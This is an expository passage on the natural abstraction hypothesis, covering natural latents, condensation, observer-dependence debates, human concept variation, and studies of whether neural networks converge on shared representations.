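The landowner's idea of a tree could easily be like Bob's latent. It may include much of what trees have in common and also something particular to her, such as the oak outside her window or her habit of not counting the hazel. From her concept we could recover the part that trees share. But an AI that follows the first reading of her request needs to compute her concept from its own variables. The theorem guarantees this is possible only if her concept is natural. If it isn't, the AI may still be able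 to do it, but only if it has also learned the extra facts about her.

### How far the guarantee goes

The agreement assumption is hardest to satisfy when the AI predicts much better than the person does, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most. If Bob has studied the coin's shape and knows that it lands heads 80% of the time, he gives ten heads a much higher probability than Alice does, and the theorem as stated does not apply to them. However, Alice and Bob only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, which can be a small part of what they observe.

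*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* proves a result that helps a little with disagreement between agents. If a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of distributions, and stays so when the proportions change, then it is also approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. The probabilities for our flips are a mixture of those for a 20% coin and those for an 80% coin. An agent that thinks 80% coins are rare and one that is certain it holds an 80% coin could therefore both treat the bias as natural, although the second would already know its value.

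Even when one latent is a function of another, the function may be hard to find. If Bob memorises the first batch, anyone can get the bias from his latent by counting heads. If he stores the batch in a cipher, his latent still determines the bias, and the entropies are the same, but nobody without the key could read it. An AI's internal variables might be more like the cipher. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle. Two agents who want to talk would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

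### Having a value that nobody knows

A natural latent can exist even if nobody knows its value. For example, two oak woods might be so far apart that no tree in one is closely related to a tree in the other. Their oaks would still share most of their genome, and every tree would carry a copy of the shared sequence in its cells. A geneticist could recover that sequence from either wood. Once we know what it makes oaks do, we can learn little about one wood from the details of the other. So the shared genome nearly meets both conditions, with the woods as X₁ and X₂.

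It met them equally in 1500, when nobody had heard of DNA. People knew that acorns grow into oaks, not beeches, and that an oak they had not yet seen would have the same lobed leaves. From this they could infer that something passes the likeness from tree to seedling. Their world-models had a latent variable for it, but they knew almost nothing about its value. An individual concept can therefore refer to a natural abstraction even if the person who has the concept knows almost nothing about what the abstraction contains.

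The consensus genome of dogs is a natural latent that takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, and nobody remembers any of it when they meet a dog. This counts against the simplest account of why minds would use natural latents, that they are the shortest summaries worth remembering. People still think of dogs as separate animals that share a common nature, which is how a model with this natural latent would be organised. Wentworth and Lorell suggest some reasons why organising a model this way is useful, but regard the question as open.

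The definition's results also depend on which variables we start from. In this example, we can recover the genome from a wood if X₁ is the full physical state of the trees, but not if X₁ is only what a farmer can see from the road.

Given those variables, the world determines the natural latents. For example, the parts could be chunks of water in a sealed tank. While the water is liquid, the natural latents are quantities such as temperature and pressure, and we can't infer the position of one chunk from the position of another. When the water freezes into a loose block of ice, we can infer the position and angle of every piece from those of any other, so the natural latents also include the position and angle of the block.

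### Dogs, atoms and the number three

The strict form of redundancy, sometimes called strong redundancy, is too demanding a condition for everyday concepts. If we divide a dog into atoms, "this is a dog" fails the condition almost completely, because nobody can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog. An identical atom could be in a cat or an elephant.

A weaker version requires only that we can recover the latent when any one part is missing. "Dog" passes easily, because we can lose a great many atoms and still recognise the animal, but far more fragile variables pass too. Wentworth has suggested looking for an intermediate condition, such as being able to recognise a dog from most random selections of 2% of its atoms. He hoped this would imply that the atoms are related in some simple way once we know that they form a dog.

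Being able to recover a variable from small selections of a system's parts does not by itself guarantee that the parts are independent given that variable. Suppose every part stores one point on the same straight line, and the latent is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Any two parts determine the line, and so the height. But once we know the height, one more point determines the whole line and the contents of every other part, so the parts are as far from independent as they could be. Wentworth's counterexamples need parts that can each hold an enormous amount of information, so the guarantee might hold if that amount were limited.

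The usual remedy is to choose larger parts. A tuft of hair contains the dog's DNA, and a photograph of its head is usually enough for a person to recognize it. This does not work for everything. In a precisely built machine, the position of one arm may fit two quite different jobs, and only all the arms together show which one it is. "What the machine is doing" is therefore not redundant over the arms, even though it looks like a reasonable abstraction.

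Numbers fit the definition even worse. Three oaks, three wishes and three turns of a gear have something in common, and any alien that can count would presumably agree. But it is hard to find a system over which "three" is the natural latent. If the parts are the three oaks, we can't tell from any one of them how many others are nearby. If the parts are different groups of three things, the number is the same in every group only because we picked the groups that way. Since it cannot vary, it is redundant only in the trivial sense that any constant is, and knowing it doesn't help us predict one group from another.

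*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* mentions a related puzzle about colour as a possible use for its theorem. The patches of one red object share a colour, as do the patches of another, and the puzzle is what makes both of these natural latents instances of the same thing, redness. The post proves the theorem but leaves its application to colour for later.

Even "tree" is hard to capture in a single variable. Suppose a system's parts are three firs and three acacias. What all six have in common cannot mediate between them, because the firs resemble one another in further ways. If we add what the firs share, we lose redundancy, because nobody can learn what firs share from an acacia. No single variable meets both conditions, so the obvious fix is to use several, one for trees in general and one for each kind.

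### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) does this systematically. Abram Demski explains the idea in his review, *Condensation* (2025), with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks answer from notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions. For each visitor, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of that visitor's questions. The only quantity to minimize is the amount of text fetched.

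The manager of the desk should put material that two answers share into a notebook with both tags. A visitor who asks about fluid mechanics and population dynamics needs differential equations for both, and fetching the same chapter twice would be wasteful. The most compressed file of everything the desk knows might take up less space than the notebooks, but a clerk would have to unpack all of it to answer any question. Demski's follow-up post, *Condensation and relevance*, calls the advantage of the notebooks "local relevance", because a typical question needs only a small part of the information.

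In the mathematical version, the questions become given variables, the notebooks become latent variables, and the amount of text becomes entropy. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small case. A fair coin flip determines the topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen at random from two options, cat or dog for animals and hammer or saw for tools. There are four bits in total, one for the topic and one for each word. If someone asks about the first two words, the answer contains three bits.

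| Where the topic is stored | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 |
| Once, tagged with all three words | 3 |
| Once, tagged only with words 2 and 3 | 4 |

In the last row, the first word has no access to the shared notebook and needs its own copy of the topic, so the clerk fetches the topic twice. The middle arrangement is the only one in which the clerk fetches no more than the information requested, and this holds for every possible set of questions. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. In this scheme a concept has a scope as well as content, and a good concept with the wrong scope makes the clerk fetch more than was requested.

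Eisenstat's main theorem is that any two sufficiently good condensations of the same given variables approximately agree. The agreement covers each latent taken together with all the more general ones, so one agent may put a fact in the notebook for trees and another may repeat part of it in the notebook for firs. For the six trees, the condensation has one latent tagged with all of them, one with the firs, one with the acacias, and a separate one for each tree's peculiarities. The latents for individual trees are not natural latents, which contain only shared information.

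*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) compares the two theories. It shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, in which there is one shared latent at the top and nothing between it and the individual parts. It also shows that any approximate condensation yields an approximate natural latent of the weaker kind for each group of parts, which can still be recovered when any one part is missing. It yields the stronger kind only if there is almost no further structure within the group. The firs and acacias don't meet this condition, because the trees within each species have further features in common. Condensation is therefore the more general theory, though natural latents are easier to work with.

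Condensation does not escape the problem with atoms, at least in its perfect form. Gillen and Chiang report that a condensation can be perfect only if each part on its own determines all the latents above it, which is strong redundancy again. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes this requirement. In an "almost perfect" condensation, a latent only has to be recoverable from a sufficiently large selection of the parts it concerns. In the post's main example, which is artificial, the latents are the biases of a set of dice, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of a few of them. No single observation reveals any of the biases, but they can be recovered from enough observations spread evenly over the dice.

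In a more natural example, the given variables are the colours at different points of a scene containing a tree, and the latents are the tree's rough position and the shape of one of its branches. If the tree is much larger than the branch, we can locate it without looking at the branch, and the two latents separate neatly. But when they are similar in size, we may need the branch to find the tree, and the theorem no longer gives a clean one-to-one match. The post raises the possibility of a weaker result in some cases, in which each variable in one agent's model is determined by a small number of variables in the other's. An AI could still translate between such models, although neither would contain the other's concept as a single variable.

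Demski himself has doubts about the theory. Some sets of given variables have no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one. The theory counts the effort of fetching information but ignores the effort of thinking about it, so it is at best a partial model of a mind. The rule that a clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible. The central claim has also had little testing. Kirchner used the scores to compare several ways of extracting features from small language models, but did not check whether two good arrangements agree on their concepts.

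Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. He would rather explain how agents can share concepts without that assumption. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics does not yet reflect this difference, because it also gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to equivalent ways of writing them. That set is correct relative to the given variables, which both agents must share before the theorem applies, just as Alice and Bob must share X₁ and X₂. Eisenstat avoids calling these variables observations, because dividing what one observes into variables already involves some concepts.

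## Does a natural abstraction depend on the observer?

Somebody has to choose the variables that Alice and Bob share. If that choice reflects what the chooser can perceive or wants, a natural abstraction may depend on the observer.

The claim that natural abstractions do not depend on observers can mean three things. The weakest, *independence of minds*, means that the pattern exists even if no particular agent tracks it. *Independence of senses* means that observers with very different senses would find the same pattern, and *independence of goals* means that observers who wanted different things would find it too. The genome that oaks share is independent of minds, since it existed long before anyone knew of it. But an AI may have different sensors from its users and may want different things, so alignment researchers also need to know whether a pattern is independent of senses and goals.

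### Patterns that nobody has noticed

Even useless abstractions can exist without an observer. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. That point would have an exact location even if he had never thought of it, but it is no use to anybody. A planet's centre of gravity is just as abstract, yet physicists can use it to predict orbits.

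Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit report, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and he then adds random noise. Reporting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but it may be shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient list takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730, and at 50% it takes all 900 and no trace of the bars is left. Under this test, creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that already existed but that people had missed.

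Real patterns in this sense are independent of minds, but the same data can contain several of them. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder on each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett concludes that two patterns can be equally real and that the choice between them may be up to the observer. He borrows another example from biology, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

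The philosopher McAllister raises a similar difficulty about science. Data contain many patterns, and scientists need some way to tell which ones are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds suggests looking for a mechanism. For Boyd, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that keep occurring together because a mechanism in the world causes them to. Members need not have every property, and there can be borderline cases.

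The whitebark pine, for example, is an upright tree in mild places and a sprawling shrub high in the mountains, where a few other species also grow as shrubs. A hiker who notices only the shapes of plants will mistakenly group the shrubby pines with those other species. Someone who also examines the pines' cones, needles and seedlings will need the concept of the species to explain what the upright and shrubby pines have in common. Inheritance produces these similarities whether or not anyone notices them, so the hiker's mistake doesn't count against the species being a natural abstraction.

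Looking for a mechanism doesn't settle whether the aspen grove is one thing or many, though. Shared roots and genes make the grove a single organism, but each trunk also grows its own wood and leaves, which die together when someone fells the trunk. Boyd allowed for both answers, because he held that a kind is natural relative to how a field of inquiry uses it. A geneticist who counts organisms and a forester who counts trunks could both be using natural kinds.

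### The agent who cares about one molecule

A gas is a harder test because it seems to have only one good summary. Alignment researcher Martín Soto challenged even this example in a published exchange with Wentworth, suggesting that people find pressure useful because they are large-scale patterns themselves and so care about such patterns. An agent that cared only about the position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

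Wentworth replied that pressure would be natural for that agent too. Suppose it has data on the gas now and wants to predict where the molecule will be later. Pressure, volume and temperature summarise almost everything the agent could learn from the gas's present state about its state much later. The molecule's position is part of that later state, so the same three numbers summarise what the agent can learn about the molecule. He allowed an exception for an agent that cares only about, say, the tenth binary digit of the position. That agent can't do better than a blind guess, so it doesn't need any abstraction.

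Soto was not convinced. Grouping the possible arrangements of the molecules by pressure gives quite different groups from grouping them by the position of one molecule. The agent learns nothing about where that molecule is from the pressure, so tracking the pressure won't help.

Wentworth answered that an agent can track only what its observations allow it to distinguish. Chaos prevents it from predicting the molecule's future position. As a rough illustration, suppose each collision in air multiplies an error in a molecule's position by 100. An observer who initially knows every position to within a trillionth of a molecule's width will be wrong by a full width after six collisions, which take about a billionth of a second. Real observations are far less precise, so the agent can track only pressure, volume and temperature, though it can choose to ignore some of that information too.

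Soto then pointed out that this implies an observer with different senses might have different natural abstractions, because an agent's senses determine which distinctions it can make, and the natural abstractions are whatever summarises those distinctions. Goals might matter too, if we define an abstraction as a summary for predicting one chosen variable instead of everything the agent can observe. Wentworth agreed.

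The two men were partly talking about different properties. For the agent who cares about one molecule, the three numbers are sufficient, because no other fact it could observe would improve its forecast. But they aren't all necessary, because its best forecast is that the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, and that requires knowing only the box. Because of chaos, the agent doesn't need an unusual summary for its unusual goal, but it also has no reason to form a concept of pressure.

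Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, also treat abstractions as depending partly on the observer and partly on the world. They reject the view that entropy, a standard measure of disorder in physics, only measures an observer's ignorance, since that would mean an ice cube melts because somebody has become sufficiently ignorant of it. They start with what an observer can measure and wants to predict, then group together all histories of measurements that give the same probabilities for future ones. These groups form the coarsest summary that predicts as well as the full history. Once the observer has chosen what to measure, the physics determines the groups.

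This procedure can correct for limited senses. For example, an observer who measures only the position of a ball rolling at constant speed cannot predict its next position from its present one. The last two positions are enough, because they give the ball's velocity. The observer therefore has to add velocity to the description, and ends up with the same variables as someone who could measure velocity directly.

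The initial choice can still affect the result. Measuring the density of a fluid at many places gives a finer description than measuring only totals, and both can be accurate. If someone checks the pressure and energy of a litre of gas only once a year, neither will help to predict the next reading. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions", although every question has a definite answer.

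They can still compare descriptions objectively once someone has chosen the variables and the time steps. In their calculation, specifying the energy of a cubic centimetre of argon takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of those, or 87%, carry information about its energy a millisecond later. A complete description of the molecules takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of those carry information about the molecules a nanosecond later. So a larger share of the energy description is predictive, even over an interval a million times as long.

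### How to divide the world into variables

Even observers who receive the same information can divide it into variables in different ways. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in their 2023 review that every definition of a natural abstraction available at the time depended on such a division. Their example is a pair of particles that are always on the same side of a central point.

Suppose a farmer flips a coin each morning to decide whether to take two sheep to a pasture 100 metres east or west of a gate. Each sheep then strays a few metres east or west, independently of the other, and the distances follow the same bell curve. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions of the sheep. The choice of pasture is very nearly a perfect natural latent, because we can infer it from either sheep's position, and once we know it, knowing where one sheep is doesn't help us predict where the other is.

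We could instead describe the sheep by their midpoint and the gap between them, meaning the distance and direction from the first to the second. These two variables contain the same information as the two positions. But the second sheep may be three metres east of the first in either pasture, so we can't tell from the gap which pasture they are in. The gap and the midpoint are independent, so the choice of pasture is no longer a natural latent over the new variables. Physicists often use both kinds of description, and neither is obviously the right one.

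Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, because causes act locally. The natural variables are the states of small regions of space and time. Using variables that mix the states of five distant regions would make no sense, and an agent's senses don't normally provide such mixtures. People can still describe each region in different ways, for example in metres or yards, without changing the information it shares with other regions.

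The reviewers remained tentatively sceptical. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it seems reasonable, but it mixes regions in the way Wentworth wants to exclude. Allowing only local changes of description may not exclude it, because many overlapping local changes can add up to one that involves the whole system. A physicist who commented on the review said that researchers face the same problem when they look for quantum variables that many separate systems record, and that several of these researchers also rely on locality in space.

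Wentworth's reply seems good enough for observers that have to learn about the world through physical sensors. A physicist who uses a centre of mass calculates it from measurements made at particular places. Eyes, noses and radio antennas also respond to what reaches them at particular places, so observers who rely on different senses could start from the same regions. But locality does not determine how large those regions should be, for example whether to divide a dog into atoms or tufts of hair.

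### What would count as evidence against the hypothesis?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. It argues that when two systems form the same abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems are similar. It also asks defenders of the hypothesis under what circumstances they would accept finding two systems that don't share an abstraction as a refutation.

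Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can explain why some systems lack certain abstractions. A system with a black-and-white camera may never form an abstraction for blue because its camera doesn't record color. A Sentinel Islander has no concept of a laptop because he has never come across one. A tarantula would not understand Bulgaria, even if taught about it, because its brain is too small. These explanations are reasonable, but each adds a condition to the hypothesis. With enough conditions, it reduces to the nearly trivial claim that identical systems in identical circumstances form identical abstractions.

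To isolate the effect of goals, the author imagines two programs playing a game on a six-by-six grid that starts as a random arrangement of black and white squares. Each program can see the whole grid, move a cursor and flip the colour of the square under it. Both programs must be short, so neither can store a separate instruction for every square. Program A gets points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Program B gets points for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the edge. The author did not train the programs but suspects that A would form abstractions for the top and bottom halves and B for the centre and the edge.

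This seems right, and A's abstractions wouldn't help B. Each half contains 18 squares, of which 8 are in the central block, so B learns nothing about whether a square is central from knowing which half it is in. B is like Soto's agent, who learns the pressure but still doesn't know where the molecule is.

One defender replied that the hypothesis is not so easy to protect from falsification. To converge, systems must interact with mostly the same environment, but they don't need similar senses, goals or constraints. The more their senses differ, the more capable they must be to converge. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, for example, but both became useful abstractions as human capabilities grew. If systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis, provided that their goals reward fairly general abilities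 and the systems have those abilities.

The defender also expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set. Weaker agents may use different subsets of it, but abstractions should not vary continuously from agent to agent. One agent might track the speed of the gear in the mill and another its temperature. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, the hypothesis rules out agents that track combined quantities such as speed^α × temperature^β, each with its own values of α and β. If capable agents commonly did this, it would count against the hypothesis.

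When the author asked whether it was impossible to model the world without natural abstractions, the defender said it was possible but far less efficient. An agent could simulate everything at the quantum level, which would be accurate but might take exponentially more computing power. It could also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, and make mistakes. Only natural abstractions let an agent reason correctly with little computing power.

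The grid game doesn't refute this version of the hypothesis. The squares start with random colours, so knowing one square's colour doesn't help predict another's, and the grid has no structure for an abstraction to capture except what the scoring rules add. Suppose instead that one coin flip decided the starting colour of the whole top half and another decided the bottom half. If the programs could see only the square under the cursor and had little time, both programs would do better by learning about the halves, whatever they scored points for.

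Another commenter suggested letting both programs play on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so A would have a reason to learn about the centre and the edge even though its own score doesn't depend on them. People and AI systems also share a world, and an AI that has to predict people has a reason to learn their concepts. But the AI then learns a concept because people have it, which is not evidence that the concept is natural.

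The author's question still challenges the condition about general abilities. If a system fails to form an expected abstraction and defenders conclude from this alone that its abilities are not general enough, no result could count against the hypothesis. A fair test would have to first measure the abilities separately, on tasks chosen in advance, and then compare the abstractions. Alex Altair, whose conversation with the author prompted the essay, suggested a more gradual test, in which small changes in a system's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and it should take enormously different goals to change them a lot. The author knew of no work that had made this precise.

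### What a capable observer could learn

Soto also asked why Wentworth was not worried about using natural abstractions to understand an AI. The AI might come to care about molecular squiggles and track them with concepts that no human would recognise.

Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He compared them to a board game in which players do not find out how to win until late. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources and information and build tools useful in many situations. An agent with goals like this has reason to learn many natural abstractions and become good at picking up new ones. He claimed that people already have this ability and could understand the squiggles too once they paid attention.

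Soto extended the argument to the senses. With thermal cameras, for example, people can now think about infrared almost as if they saw it. He thought it reasonable to expect that agents that keep adding to their senses would end up able to make similar distinctions, but he wanted more quantitative arguments, and neither of them offered any.

A reader objected that being able to learn a new abstraction from observations is different from being able to understand another agent's. An abstraction may depend on many layers of simpler ones, and an agent with limited time and memory may never learn enough of them to reach it. The gas example doesn't show this difficulty because it has no useful levels between the molecules and the three summary numbers. A richer environment may have a huge number of natural abstractions at many levels, and agents with different goals would learn different small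 subsets of them.

On this evidence, natural abstractions don't depend on the observer's mind, at least once we have fixed the parts of the system and their scale. Their independence from the observer's senses is weaker, and holds only for observers who share an environment and are capable enough to make up for what their senses miss. An agent's goals affect which abstractions it uses, but not which are available to learn. The claim that very capable agents will learn most of the same abstractions is still a conjecture.

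*Convergence of abstractions*, a short research note, addresses when people's abstractions differ because someone has made an error and when they differ because people have different goals. The hiker who sorts pines by shape is making an error that a closer look at the trees would correct. The landowner and her AI could examine the whole aspen grove together and still disagree about whether the felling does any harm.

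## Do people and AI systems form the same concepts?

It would help the landowner a lot if her AI's concept of a tree were already similar to hers. Researchers have tested for this kind of agreement by comparing people with other people, AI models with other models, and AI models with people.

Two minds may share a concept because the structure of the world leads both to it, as the natural abstraction hypothesis claims, or because both learned it from the same people. An alien who knew the Earth only from English novels would soon have the concept of a gentleman, but this wouldn't show that the concept is a natural abstraction.

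### Differences between people

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each person compared one target, either one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians, with all 36 pairs of the other nine in its group. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not just guessing.

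The researchers then sorted the people who had judged the same target into groups with similar answers. Their statistical model added a group only if this made the answers much easier to predict, allowing for how often people contradict themselves. With up to a hundred people per target, this produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

A sample of this size will miss some rare variants. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they solve it by looking at how many species turned up only once or twice. If n is the number of individuals in the sample, f₁ the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice, the basic formula adds

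((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

to the number of species observed. Suppose a hundred people fall into ten groups, of which four contain one person and two contain two people. The formula adds 0.99 × 16/4, or about 4, for an estimated total of 14. Using a refined version, Marti and colleagues estimated that between about 5 and 50 variants exist in the population, depending on the word. They summarise their results as at least ten to thirty variants for even common nouns. The chance that two random people share a variant was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

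A second experiment used a different method and found similar numbers. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

People were mostly unaware of these differences. In the first experiment, they guessed how many people out of a hundred would agree with each of their answers. The typical guess was about two thirds, and it hardly changed as the true figure rose from almost zero to 80%. The landowner is therefore unlikely to warn her AI that the hazel doesn't count, because she probably assumes everyone else would leave it out too.

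The results suggest that people who share a word often have different individual concepts. But the study did not ask anyone to pick out finches. One person may think of a finch as a small flying thing and another as a relative of the dinosaurs, and they may disagree about penguins but still point to the same birds in a garden. Their concepts could share a natural core and differ in what each person has added, as Bob's concept of the coin included a flip that Alice's left out. The clustering method assigns people to separate groups even if their answers vary smoothly, so we can't infer from the number of groups whether concepts come in a discrete set, as defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis expect.

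People sometimes disagree about what a word covers, mostly in borderline cases. In the 1970s, the linguist William Labov showed that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, and that they disagree more about unusual vessels than about typical ones. People can often ignore such differences, or leave them to specialists. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without agreeing on concepts, describes the philosophical idea of a division of linguistic labour, in which knowledge of what words mean varies with people's expertise. But specialists' definitions are not always the ones used. The US Supreme Court once ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of the word instead of the botanical one.

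### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can run a similar test on neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. Researchers can therefore compare two networks by checking which inputs each one puts close together. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the same position has different meanings in the two networks and the lists may differ in length.

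The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* measures how much two networks overlap in which photographs they place close together. For a photograph of an oak, we list the ten photographs in a collection that network A places closest to it, and the ten that network B places closest. If three photographs are on both lists, the score for the oak is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all the photographs, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

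In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) computed this score for 78 vision models. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision models with language models, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and checked whether pictures that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models better. They concluded that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality", and named the hypothesis after Plato, who compared what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave.

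They suggest several reasons for convergence. The more tasks a model has to do, the fewer ways there are to do all of them well. A larger model is more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Wentworth and Lorell gave a similar reason for expecting minds to use natural latents.

Huh and colleagues also show, for an idealised world, how pictures and words could lead to the same representation. Some networks learn by telling apart pairs of observations that occur close together and pairs chosen at random. In the best solution to this task, the similarity between the representations of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

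log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

The ratio inside the brackets is how many times more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for words. A network trained only on pictures and a network trained only on words will then learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out some of what a picture shows. Suppose 10% of scenes contain snow, 20% contain pines, and 6% contain both. Snow and pines then occur together 0.06/(0.1 × 0.2) = 3 times as often as chance would predict. Now suppose people who write captions always mention snow, but mention pines in only a quarter of the scenes that have both and in half of the scenes that have pines without snow. The words "snow" and "pine" then appear together in 1.5% of captions, and "pine" appears in 8.5%. The ratio falls to 0.015/(0.1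 × 0.085), or about 1.8, so a network that learned from the captions would represent snow and pines as less closely related than one that learned from the pictures.

The highest score that Huh and colleagues found between a vision model and a language model was 0.16. On average, fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched, although chance alone would give a score of only about 0.01. The researchers left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

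### How much agreement is left

Some of the evidence for convergence came from other measures, which compare all the distances in two representations at once. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that these measures can give high scores to networks with nothing in common. Wider networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which makes accidental correlations more likely. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score highly by accident. Large networks are both wider and deeper, so they would appear to converge even if they did not.

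Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture is paired with the wrong one, and see what score remains. If τ is a score that shuffled pairs exceed only 5% of the time, a raw score s becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 and a large one 0.50, but τ is 0.30 for the small model and 0.42 for the large one. The corrected scores are both about 0.14, and the improvement has disappeared.

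Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its match with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a widely used measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. Models increasingly agreed about which inputs were neighbours but not about how far apart they were. For example, two models might both place oaks next to beeches, but one might treat them as almost identical and the other as only loosely related. Gröger and colleagues proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours.

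Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse, because it was measured on only 1,024 pictures. If a collection that small contains two cars, each is probably the other's nearest neighbour in any competent model. In a collection of millions, a vision model might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption to one that names the same make.

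Enlarging the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items lowered the score between a vision model and a language model from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every dozen pictures. This is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so high scores were still possible. The score between vision and language held steady only if the neighbourhood grew with the collection, for example by counting the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

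Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend with ability continued in newer language models. It didn't when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. A line fitted to the original models predicted each newer model's match with vision less accurately than the newer models' average match did. The trend partly continued on two tests of more basic language ability, so the answer depends on how we measure ability.

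Missing information could explain some of the gap, since a short caption rarely describes a car's pose. Longer captions helped, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, the models still ordered the distances between pictures differently, and the match between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% as strong as the match between vision models. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. A tick perceives gradients of heat and a bat perceives echoes, and their worlds may overlap only a little.

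Researchers still disagree about what these measures show. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what models are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that show convergence differ from those that don't both in what they compare and in whether they look at small neighbourhoods or the whole collection. This makes it hard to conclude that models agree locally and disagree globally.

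The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts some of this pattern. If X₁ is a picture and X₂ is its caption, a natural latent over the two can contain only what we could recover from either one alone. For a picture of a car, that would usually include the car's presence but not its pose. So we should expect vision and language models to agree about categories and differ about details that only one of them receives. It is harder to explain in this way why longer captions don't close the gap.

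But the hypothesis doesn't require concepts to have the same neighbours across agents. Suppose one gardener files her plant cards by Latin name and another files his by flowering date, and every card gives both. Each could find any plant in the other's cabinet, though the neighbouring cards would be different. Likewise, the translation theorem guarantees that we can compute one agent's natural latent from another agent's variables, but it doesn't involve distances.

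### Translating between models

A more direct test is to translate one network's representations into another's. In one method, called stitching, researchers connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a simple adapter and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues describe a 2015 study that successfully matched a vision model trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise places. The early layers were easier to exchange than the later ones, which suggests that networks represent edges and textures more similarly than they represent kinds of things.

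Researchers normally train such an adapter on examples that both networks have represented. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for text models that needs no matched examples. It uses a set of representations from each model, without information about which ones represent the same text, or whether any do.

This is like matching two unlabeled star maps drawn at different angles. If the stars form the same pattern on both, someone can rotate one map until it fits the other. The method trains a translator to convert one model's representations into a form indistinguishable from the second model's own, and to recover the originals when translating back.

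The second condition would be easy to meet alone, since any reversible code can be converted back to the original. The first requires the translator's output to fit the overall pattern of the second model's representations. If the two models' patterns were very different, there would be little reason to expect a translation that met both conditions to preserve the meaning of the texts.

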